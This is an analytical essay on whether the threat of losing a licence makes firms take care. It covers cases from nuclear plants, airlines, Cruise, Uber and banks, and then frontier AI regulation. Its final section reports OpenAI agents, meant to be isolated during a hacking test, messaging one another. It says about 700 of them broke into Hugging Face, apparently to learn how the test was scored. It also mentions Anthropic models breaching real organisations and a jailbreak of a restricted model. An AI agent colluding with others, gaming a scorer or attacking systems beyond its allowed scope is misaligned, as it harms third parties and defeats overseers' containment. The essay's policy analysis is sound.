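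Earlier research gives little reason to expect a large effect from ordinary mine enforcement. MSHA inspects every underground coal mine at least once a quarter, so infrequent visits cannot explain any failure of its rules. In *Data Mining Mining Data*, Kniesner and Leeth estimated more than 200 versions of a model of mine safety, deliberately looking for the most favourable result, but most versions showed no statistically significant effect on injuries. Their data come from years when no mine had ever been in pattern status, so the results cover inspections and fines without a believable threat of withdrawal.

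### How to isolate the threat

A better study of the mines would copy the Quebec test. MSHA publishes its criteria, and operators can check every month how close they are to meeting them. Because injuries count relative to the average for the same type of mine, two mines with identical records can differ in how close they are. If the closer mine improves more, its record cannot be the reason. Helland and Tabarrok (2007) used a similar idea to study California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction brings at least 25 years in prison. They found that offenders with two strikes were slower to reoffend than offenders with two convictions but only one strike.

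For licences, researchers could use differences in V that come from the law. A firm whose licence expires next year and cannot be renewed has less to lose than one with 20 years left. If expiry dates depend only on when the government issued the licences, firms with little time left should take less care than similar firms with more. But the two groups must have plants of similar age, because old equipment fails more often even when operators are careful. Opening some markets to competition before others would also change V, but it would change prices, staffing and investment too.

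An experiment could vary only the threat of losing a licence. A regulator of many small businesses, such as haulage firms, could tell a randomly chosen half that they will lose their licences if they are found at fault for a serious accident. The other half would face a fine instead. Inspections, publicity and every other penalty would be the same for both groups. The regulator would have to keep to these rules for years, because firms would soon notice if it did not.

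Accidents were too rare for the researchers to rely on them to measure the threat's effect. If the threat made every firm careful, and so reduced the yearly accident rate from 3% to 1%, they would need to observe about 765 firms in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it changed the conduct of only one firm in four, they would need nearly 17,000 in each group.

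Researchers would learn much more from unannounced tests of care. Suppose that 10% of careful firms and 30% of careless ones fail such a test. A study would then need about 60 firms in each group to detect the effect if the threat changed every firm's conduct, and about 1,250 if it changed one in four. But the researchers would have to keep the results from the regulator, because otherwise the tests would become inspections and firms would respond to those instead.

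A positive result would show that the threat of losing a licence makes firms take more hidden care when the regulator is known to carry it out, but not that the largest firms believe the threat. A regulator can close a haulage firm without much disruption because other hauliers will take over its customers within days. The owners of a power station will judge the threat by what regulators did the last time a power station had an accident.

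## When regulators have withdrawn licences after harm, and when they have not

In March 1979 part of the core melted in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power stations, ordered the undamaged first reactor to stay shut. It did not revoke that reactor's licence, and the owner restarted it in October 1985.

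The length of a suspension matters as much as whether the regulator imposes one, because a suspension costs the owners only the profits from the years in which the firm is shut. At a discount rate of 10%, a three-month suspension would cost the example firm a little over 2% of its licence's value, two years 17%, five years 38% and six and a half years 46%, not counting repairs and idle staff. If the regulator suspended the licence for five years after every accident, the licence would have to be worth about $13bn, instead of $5bn, to make the firm take care. With two-year suspensions it would have to be worth about $29bn, and with three-month suspensions over $200bn.

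### Reactors that came back

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut its Peach Bottom station because operators had been sleeping in the control room, though nobody had been harmed. The company had to convince the NRC that it had dealt with the problem, and the first of the two reactors restarted in April 1989. By then the company's chairman and president had left, and the NRC had fined the company $1.25m and dozens of operators smaller sums.

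At Davis-Besse, in Ohio, the NRC was slower to act. In autumn 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the operator, persuaded them to wait until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency's wish to spare FirstEnergy expense had strongly influenced the delay.

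After the discovery, the NRC kept Davis-Besse shut until March 2004. The outage cost FirstEnergy roughly $600m. The company also paid a $5.45m fine and $28m to settle a criminal case over false statements to the NRC. The shutdown therefore cost it about 18 times as much as the two penalties combined.

The agency hesitated to stop a running reactor but was firm about keeping a stopped one shut. Delay keeps a running plant running, because somebody must decide to stop it, and keeps a stopped plant shut, because it needs permission to restart. Closing one station is easier than closing a whole industry because other stations can supply its customers, as they did during both shutdowns, though at a higher price.

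Davis-Besse has had no serious accident in the two decades since. This is weak evidence that the shutdown made its operator careful. At the accident rates in the example, a careful plant has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a serious accident, and a careless one has a 54% chance.

### Firms whose customers could go elsewhere

An aircraft flown by ValuJet, a low-fare American airline, crashed in the Florida Everglades on 11 May 1996, killing all 110 people aboard. The FAA had begun a 120-day review of the airline in February and intensified it after the crash, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported. Inspectors found that ValuJet had repeatedly flown aircraft with broken or badly fitted equipment. The airline was then grounded. Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996) reported that the grounding embarrassed the Transportation Secretary and the head of the FAA,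 who had both insisted after the crash that ValuJet was safe.

ValuJet stopped flying on 17 June under a consent order that grounded 51 aircraft and put 4,000 people out of work, Lopez reported for FlightGlobal. The order also made the airline pay $2m towards the cost of the inspections, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Consent Decree With ValuJet Requires Three-Part Program*. The FAA returned ValuJet's certificate on 29 August. On 26 September, 101 days after the grounding, the U.S. Department of Transportation declared the airline fit to resume flying, according to the department's *Final Order* (1996).

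The flight attendants' union had objected that the same chairman and president still ran ValuJet after the crash. Another objector wanted the Department of Transportation to refuse to let ValuJet fly again, to deter future low-fare airlines, but the department's task was to decide whether ValuJet was fit to fly. It saw no reason to remove the president, and the FAA assigned extra inspectors to the airline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet May Be Back in the Air Next Week*.

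ValuJet probably suffered the smaller part of its loss during the 101 days it was grounded. When it resumed flying, it had 15 jets and many customers stayed away. In 1997 it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name. The crash had reduced the licence's value before the regulator acted, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the owners' loss came from the grounding.

Theranos, a blood-testing company, lost its licence after much less visible harm. American laboratories need a certificate from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency. CMS inspected Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, in 2015, the year the Wall Street Journal began publishing investigations of the company's technology. PBS reported that the inspectors found deficiencies that put patients in immediate jeopardy. On 18 March 2016, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid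 Services (2016) wrote to the owners to propose sanctions.

In July Theranos announced that CMS had revoked the certificate. Revocation also barred the laboratory's owners and operators from owning or running any laboratory for at least two years, so the company would have to close its Arizona laboratory too. Klein and Leffler's mechanism depends on such a ban, because a firm that can start again under another name loses little when its licence is revoked. According to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*, Theranos replied that it had shut the Newark laboratory, rebuilt it and hired experienced managers.

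Theranos appealed the revocation in August, when it was no longer testing patients' samples at Newark (Fortune, 2016). In April 2017 CMS withdrew even this revocation and reduced the fine to $30,000, and Theranos agreed not to run laboratories for two years. It had already closed its laboratories, and it dissolved in 2018. Throughout this period, patients could use much larger laboratory companies.

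### What Cruise told the regulator

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. The suspension had no set length and did not affect testing with a safety driver, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023). In its order on driverless testing, the California DMV (2023) gave two reasons: the taxi's second movement suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely to a pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to disclose that movement at a meeting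 the day after the accident. The DMV wrote that the video Cruise had shown ended when the taxi first stopped. It learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise's employees said that they had played, or tried to play, the full video. Cruise (2024) published an inquiry by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October. According to employees, Cruise discussed the dragging fully with the city's police, fire and transport agencies that day, but those who briefed the DMV did not mention it aloud. The lawyers concluded that Cruise had meant to let the video "speak for itself", and that connection problems had probably disrupted it in three of the meetings. Fortune (2024) reported that the lawyers criticised Cruise's approach as passive and not transparent.

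The inquiry's findings on Cruise's intentions favour the company, but the lawyers had interviewed nobody from the agencies. A forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen, and that remains in dispute.

The evidence on Cruise's dealings with the federal road-safety agency is clearer. Cruise gave the agency the full video within a day, but its written report left out the dragging, and it did not correct this in a second report ten days after the accident. It later admitted to submitting a false report to influence an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). It paid $500,000 and made a three-year agreement to avoid prosecution.

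The case shows that the earlier advice to save the full penalty for concealment can be hard to follow, because concealment can be hard to prove. It is easier to prove that a required report left something out than to prove what people saw on a poor video call. A regulator can make concealment easier to prove by requiring a full written account of every accident.

Cruise never carried passengers without a driver in California again. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition (GM 2024). GM did not blame the suspension. But Waymo, which according to KQED was the only other company with state authorisation to run robotaxis in San Francisco, kept its permits. It was expanding into more cities as Cruise withdrew, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. When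 firms are competing to expand, a suspended firm can lose its market position as well as its profits during the suspension, so suspension may harm it almost as much as revocation.

### Uber's refusals in London

Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's minicab firms, refused to renew Uber's five-year licence in September 2017. Uber appealed, and in June 2018 a court gave it a 15-month licence. TfL then granted a two-month licence, but refused again in November 2019. A key reason, according to TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper to hold* (2019), was that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips.

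Neither refusal stopped Uber operating, because the law let it continue while it appealed. In September 2020 the Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) granted it a licence for another 18 months. The judge had to decide whether Uber was fit to hold a licence at the time of the hearing, not whether TfL had been right to refuse one ten months earlier. He found that Uber had mishandled the photograph fraud but had not tried to conceal it, and that despite its past failings it was now fit. TfL renewed the licence for 30 months in 2022, as IT Pro's *Uber secures 30-month licence to operate in London* reported. Another 30-month renewal runs until March 2027, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator’s licence until March 2027* (2024).

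There is good evidence that the refusals changed what Uber did. In its *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019), Transport for London (TfL) credited its first refusal with improving the firm's culture and governance. In February 2019, Uber began a programme to eliminate breaches of the rules. It also fixed weaknesses that a consultant hired by TfL had found in how it managed changes to its app. Two other consultants, one working for Uber and one for TfL, confirmed the fixes. The chair of Uber's London company conceded in court that the firm had made some changes in reaction to the regulator.

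Uber's breaches fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. London was in lockdown for much of that second quarter, so Uber had far fewer trips on which it could break rules. If trips had fallen by three-quarters and breaches per trip had stayed the same, there would have been about 14 breaches. Lockdown alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though it probably made the improvement look larger than it was.

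An auditor could observe most of what Uber improved. Consultants could test the software, and TfL could check whether drivers' insurance documents were valid. Uber's record therefore supports using a licence to enforce rules that someone can check, more than it supports the claim that a licence makes a firm take care that the regulator cannot observe.

The legal test also weakens deterrence, because a firm that expects to keep its licence by reforming after the regulator objects has less reason to take care before its first accident. It would lose only what the reforms and the dispute cost it. The example firm could skip care, saving $100m a year, until a hearing approached. ValuJet and the owners of the two nuclear stations also resumed operating by showing that they had corrected their faults. Such a test is sensible if the aim is to remove dangerous firms, because a reformed firm is no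 longer dangerous.

### Banks and a casino that stayed open

Since 1992 American law has had a procedure for ending a national bank's charter after a conviction for money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters these banks, must notify the bank that it intends to terminate the charter and then hold a hearing, but the law does not require it to end the charter. In deciding, it must consider, among other things, what senior managers knew, how far the bank has cooperated, and whether local people would lose banking services.

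In December 2012 HSBC admitted breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions, and agreed to pay about $1.92bn under a settlement that postponed prosecution for five years. Because HSBC was not convicted, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had no duty to start the procedure for withdrawing the bank's licence, and the case never reached a hearing.

According to *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, Treasury records showed that the Department of Justice's own money-laundering section recommended prosecution. Senior officials overruled it because they feared serious consequences for the financial system. The staff belonged to the party opposed to the administration, and the committee did not adopt their report, but it reproduces many of the emails and letters, including a letter from Britain's finance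 minister to his American counterpart and the head of the Federal Reserve. This is fairly direct evidence that a bank's importance can protect it. Prosecutors dropped the charges when the agreement expired in December 2017.

TD Bank was convicted after failing for more than six years to monitor about $18.3 trillion of transactions. Three money-laundering networks moved over $670m through its accounts, one of them with the help of five employees. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, TD Bank was the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, and it agreed to pay $1.8bn.

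The OCC did not terminate the bank's charter. The bank pleaded guilty to a general conspiracy charge, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Department of Justice of arranging the plea to spare the bank a hearing. A law that ties revocation to a conviction still leaves officials discretion if prosecutors can decide whether to seek a conviction and on what charge.

The OCC (2024) instead fined TD Bank $450m and stopped it from growing. Fortune (2024) reported that TD's two American banking subsidiaries may not exceed the $434bn of assets they held on 30 September 2024, and need permission to open branches or offer new products. If they miss deadlines for improving their controls, they may have to shrink by up to 7%, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. The OCC's acting head, Michael Hsu, blamed the bank for persistently putting growth before controls (OCC, 2024).

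A limit on growth can be a heavy penalty without taking service away from existing customers. If the example firm earned $550m a year and expected its profits to grow by 5% a year, its licence would be worth about $9.2bn. A permanent ban on growth would take away nearly half of that, and a five-year ban nearly a fifth, or about $1.7bn. The loss from a five-year ban is only about a third of what would be needed to make the firm take care, but a regulator is far more likely to impose such a ban than to close a large bank.

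Crown Melbourne is the only casino in the Australian state of Victoria. A royal commission reported in October 2021 that Crown had facilitated money laundering, exploited problem gamblers and was unsuitable to hold its licence. But the commissioner advised against cancelling the licence immediately, because that would harm the state's economy and innocent people. The government appointed a special manager to oversee the casino for two years. Parliament provided that the licence would then end automatically unless the regulator was satisfied that Crown had become suitable. The regulator decided in March 2024 that it had, and Crown kept its licence.

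The automatic ending made the threat more credible because the licence would end unless officials acted to save it. But the owners kept their claim on the profits under the special manager, so they did not lose V while they waited. In 2022 the private equity firm Blackstone bought the whole company for A$8.9bn. The shareholders from the years of misconduct therefore sold while the casino's licence was still in doubt, which may have lowered the price they received.

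### A dam that killed 19 people

Samarco, an iron-ore company in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, is half owned by the mining group Vale and half by its rival BHP. On 5 November 2015 its Fundão dam collapsed, killing 19 people and releasing tens of millions of cubic metres of mining waste into the Doce river. The authorities suspended its operations. Steelmakers could buy ore from other mines, but the towns around Samarco depended on it for jobs and taxes. The state granted a new operating licence in October 2019, and Samarco resumed operations in December 2020 at about a quarter of its capacity. It now filters the water out of most of its waste, so it no longer needs a dam like the one that failed.

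In January 2019, while Samarco was still shut, a dam belonging to Vale collapsed at Brumadinho, in the same state, and killed 270 people. Three years without Samarco's profits, on top of the damages, had not led Vale to make that dam safe. The dam may already have been dangerous in 2015, and making it safe would have taken time. But Samarco's suspension also put only a small part of Vale's profits at risk, because Vale's other mines kept working. A group that owns many licences may tolerate losing one unless the regulator treats them all as a single licence.

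### Whether rivals could replace the firm

The table compares ten of these cases, leaving out Three Mile Island.

| Firm | Who could act | What prompted action | Could others supply its customers? | What happened to the licence | How long it was shut | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | NRC | Sleeping operators | Yes, at a higher price | Shutdown order | 2 years | New leaders, restart |
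| Davis-Besse | NRC | Corroded reactor lid | Yes, at a higher price | NRC blocked restart | 2 years | Restart |
| ValuJet | FAA | Crash with 110 deaths, bad maintenance | Yes | Suspension by consent | 101 days | Shrank, merged |
| Theranos | CMS | Unsafe laboratory | Yes | Revocation, later withdrawn | Never reopened | Dissolved |
| Cruise | California DMV | One injured pedestrian, poor disclosure | Yes | Suspension | Never resumed | Owner ended the business |
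| Uber London | TfL | Unauthorised drivers | Largely | Two refusals, both appealed | Not shut | Fewer breaches, renewals |
| Samarco | Brazilian authorities | Dam collapse with 19 deaths | Yes, but with local job losses | Suspension | 5 years | Returned with less capacity |
| HSBC | OCC, after a conviction | Money laundering | Not easily | None | Not shut | Charges dropped |
| TD Bank | OCC, after a conviction | Money laundering | Not easily | Limit on growth | Not shut | Independent monitor |
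| Crown Melbourne | State regulator | Laundering, harm to gamblers | No | Special manager | Not shut | Found suitable |

The severity of the harm explains little about which firms had to stop or for how long. Both firms whose accidents killed people had to stop, but so did four of the other eight. If deaths made no difference to which six firms had to stop, there would still be a one-in-three chance that both firms with deaths were among them. ValuJet, with by far the most deaths, had permission to fly again within four months, while Cruise, whose taxi had injured one person, never resumed its service.

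Replaceability fits the outcomes better. Authorities stopped six of the seven firms that others could replace and none of the three that were hard to replace. The seventh replaceable firm, Uber, kept operating because the law protected it during its appeals. If replaceability made no difference, there would be a 1 in 30 chance that all three hard-to-replace firms were among the four that stayed open.

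That calculation treats the cases as a random sample, but they are famous ones. It is also easier to call a firm irreplaceable after a regulator has spared it. Finally, all three hard-to-replace firms were in trouble over money laundering, and regulators may act faster when a firm could injure someone the next day, which would produce the same split.

A case outside the table helps to tell these explanations apart. In March 2018 the European Central Bank withdrew the licence of Versobank, a small Estonian bank, after serious breaches of the rules against money laundering. This suggests that regulators will close a bank for such breaches when customers can easily do without it.

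Boeing is hard to replace, because its only large rival in airliners, Airbus, has orders for years ahead. Two crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, far more than all the accidents in the table combined. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model for 20 months but did not revoke the company's certificate to produce aircraft. After a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 a month, much the same penalty as TD Bank received. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

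The officials' stated reasons are better evidence than the count. Those who spared HSBC and Crown said harsher action would harm other people. But how easily a firm can be replaced does not explain whether it gets its licence back. Samarco, ValuJet and both nuclear stations resumed operating once they had satisfied the authorities, and CMS withdrew its revocation of Theranos's certificate. None of the ten cases ended with a permanent revocation still in force, so a firm looking at this record would fear a long suspension more than the loss of its whole licence.

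### Tesla drops a name

In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers by calling its driver-assistance system "Autopilot", since drivers still had to watch the road. The judge had recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing to avoid the sales suspension. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had complied and would keep its licences.

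The threat worked and burdened almost no one, because Tesla could comply by changing some words and the DMV could check by reading its advertisements. A regulator would find it much harder to check whether a power company had kept a promise to inspect its valves more carefully. Even so, Tesla gave up the name only when a suspension was close, although the DMV had first accused it in July 2022. Quebec's drivers behaved somewhat similarly, becoming more careful as they approached the limit.

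### What a count of revocations can show

The threat to suspend Tesla's licences changed its conduct, but Tesla would not appear in a list of suspensions. The better a threat works, the less often a regulator has to carry it out. We should therefore expect revocations to be rare when every firm believes the threat, and also when no firm does.

A regulator that revokes a licence after every accident and one that does so after only some accidents can revoke the same number of licences. Suppose an industry has 100 firms like the example firm. If the regulator revokes a licence after every accident and all the firms take care, there is an average of one accident and one revocation a year. If it revokes after only one accident in three, the threat of losing a $5bn licence is not enough to make the firms take care, so there is an average of three accidents and one revocation a year.

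A record with no revocations is weak evidence that the threat is empty. If the regulator always revokes a firm's licence after an accident, there is a 37% chance that ten careful firms all keep their licences for ten years, because none has an accident. If the regulator never revokes, the chance is 100%. Ten years without a revocation are therefore less than three times as likely when the regulator never revokes as when it always does after an accident.

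To tell whether the threat of losing a licence is credible, researchers would need a register of every serious accident, including those after which the regulator did nothing. News reports are a poor substitute because they often leave out decisions not to suspend a licence. With such a register, five accidents could be enough to tell a strict regulator from a lenient one. A regulator that revokes licences after 90% of accidents would have a 92% chance of doing so after at least four of the five, compared with 3% for a regulator that revokes them after 30%. But 100 careful firms would take about five years to have five serious accidents, and three firms would take more than 160 years.

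The register should also record, before each decision, how easily others could replace the firm. It should include near misses, which are more common than accidents. Officials' internal papers would help show why they spared a firm, as the Treasury's emails did for HSBC.

The number of revocations per accident shows whether the regulator acts, but not whether the threat of revocation makes firms take care. To find that out, researchers would need the results of unannounced tests at firms that have not had an accident. Firms that are easy to replace have more reason to fear losing their licences, so if a credible threat works, they should do better on these tests than similar firms that are hard to replace. If both groups do equally badly, the threat fails even when it is credible, and if both do equally well, something other than the licence is probably making them careful.

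## Revocation and frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, they need no licence to train or release a model in the United States or the European Union, so authorities there have no licence to revoke. But governments can sometimes take individual models off the market, as the American government did in June 2026.

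*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one, as they require licences in aviation and banking. Its reason was that enforcement usually penalises firms only after they have broken the rules. Since then, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed an agency with the power to block models, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. A standards body can withdraw only its approval, and losing that approval does a developer little harm unless customers, insurers or the law require it.

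### What governments can withdraw

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It may "request" a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and ask for the source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case.

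So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and what they had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

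California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, concerns the organisations that check AI companies. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate these "independent verification organizations" and must write procedures by January 2028 for suspending or ending a designation. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and doubts about a verifier's competence. The law does not list an accident at a verifier's client among these grounds. Clark and Hadfield, by contrast, wanted private regulators to lose their licences if they failed to deliver results.

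Hiring a verifier under SB 813 is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. If a developer's model causes harm, the developer can use an audit as some evidence in court, but the court need not accept it as conclusive. CIO Dive reported that the governor also signed a bill that creates a register of AI auditors.

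On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article that argues for licensing, calls the commitment voluntary and nonbinding. A signatory that broke the commitment would have no licence for a regulator to revoke.

Congress has passed none of the bills that would give the federal government clear power to stop a model. A 2025 Senate bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models for federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers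 Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reported that a company could pay up to $20m a day for disobeying. OpenAI's reported revenue is about $190m a day, so it might be able to afford the fine.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require safety plans, incident reports and outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the June draft it came from, the auditing rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). By 1 December, the bill's Democratic co-author was rewriting it and might proceed without her Republican partner (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats had by then won majorities in both houses of the next Congress.

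Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act comes closest to bank licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. Any AI company worth $1bn or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and charters would need reapproval every ten years.

Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model, and could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1bn of damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no other federal agency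 could suspend the model. A developer that had been careless but removed the danger before the hearing would keep its model, as Uber kept its London licence by reforming before the court decided.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra restrictions to prevent people from using it for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone's access to both models because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Its other models stayed available.

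The directive did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's restrictions. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), CNN learned that Amazon had reported it. Anthropic said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said that this had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

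Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that work with Anthropic on the risks had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious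 activity. Lutnick warned that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

Anthropic had no licence, so the episode was not a licence revocation. It was also not a response to serious harm. Anthropic said nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

It also gave developers little reason to take care. Anthropic said it had worked with the American and British governments and outside testers for thousands of hours to find weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, and that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. If the government withdraws a model whenever somebody finds a narrow jailbreak, and every model has one, a careful developer is as likely to lose its model as a careless one. The two chances in the condition for taking care are then equal, so care does nothing to protect the model, however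 valuable it is.

A risk of arbitrary withdrawal also weakens threats that do depend on care. If the example firm had a 5% chance each year of losing its licence for unrelated reasons, the licence would be worth about $3.4bn instead of $5bn. The threat of revocation after an accident would then make care worth only $69m a year to the firm, less than the $100m it costs.

Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because the government followed no formal testing process and had agreed no thresholds. It also thinks the government may simply have wanted to hurt a company it disliked. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government need not publish its reasons, which leaves a company with nothing to challenge in court. It worries that a president could use the same power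 against a model whose opinions he dislikes.

Lutnick defended the government's review of Fable as a way to align government agencies and strengthen American leadership in AI. The official's explanation to Axios supports a better defence. If a model might help attackers before the government can protect its own systems, keeping the model off the market gives the government time to protect them, however careful the developer was. This is an argument for incapacitation, and it would have been more persuasive if the government had shown that Fable could do something that other available models could not.

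The terms of the restoration could give Anthropic a reason to take care, because breaking its promises could bring the restrictions back. But the promise to cooperate is vague. According to Cato, Emil Michael, the vice-chair of a White House task force on AI, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A developer could respond by agreeing more readily to officials' requests, without becoming any safer.

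### How much a developer has to lose

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65bn by the end of July. In September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70bn. Neither figure is audited, and both extrapolate recent sales to a full year. Valuations are a better guide to what a licence is worth, because investors pay for expected profits. Common Dreams cites a New York Times report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares publicly at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion.

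If half of that value depended on permission to operate, V would be about $1 trillion. If carelessness raised the yearly chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and revocation always followed, carelessness would cost the company an expected $20bn a year. Avoiding that loss would justify a great deal of spending on testing and security. But, as in the earlier race example, it would not justify delay if skimping on care for a year would add more than about $20bn to the company's value.

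Spending commitments make delaying a model more expensive. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518bn to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The company must therefore pay roughly $41bn a year even if it holds back a model.

Such commitments can also leave the owners with little to lose. Suppose a developer's future earnings are worth $1 trillion before it pays $400bn of fixed commitments, so its owners' stake is worth $600bn. If its prospects worsen and the earnings are worth only $500bn, the stake falls by five-sixths, to $100bn. Like a bank with a nearly worthless charter, the company might then gamble on a quick release, since under limited liability its suppliers would bear much of the loss if it failed.

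### What the Hugging Face investigations revealed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, also published reports that day.

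These reports appeared six weeks after the attack, while the final report on Texas City took two years. Agents that work in text leave a detailed record, so investigators may learn more from an AI accident than from an explosion. A fast investigation also keeps the threat strong, because at a discount rate of 10%, waiting six weeks for a decision reduces the present value of the penalty by only about 1%.

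METR investigated how the agents behaved, not how hard OpenAI had tried to contain them. The failure to isolate 1,200 agents suggests that OpenAI's precautions were weak. To establish that OpenAI was at fault, a regulator would also need to know what it had spent on containment, whether its staff had warned of the danger, and what a careful developer would have done. OpenAI holds much of that evidence.

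Anthropic's record makes it harder to single out OpenAI for revocation. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies may have been careless, but if only one lost its licence, it could ask why the other had kept its own. The power companies that all neglected their valves could make the same objection.

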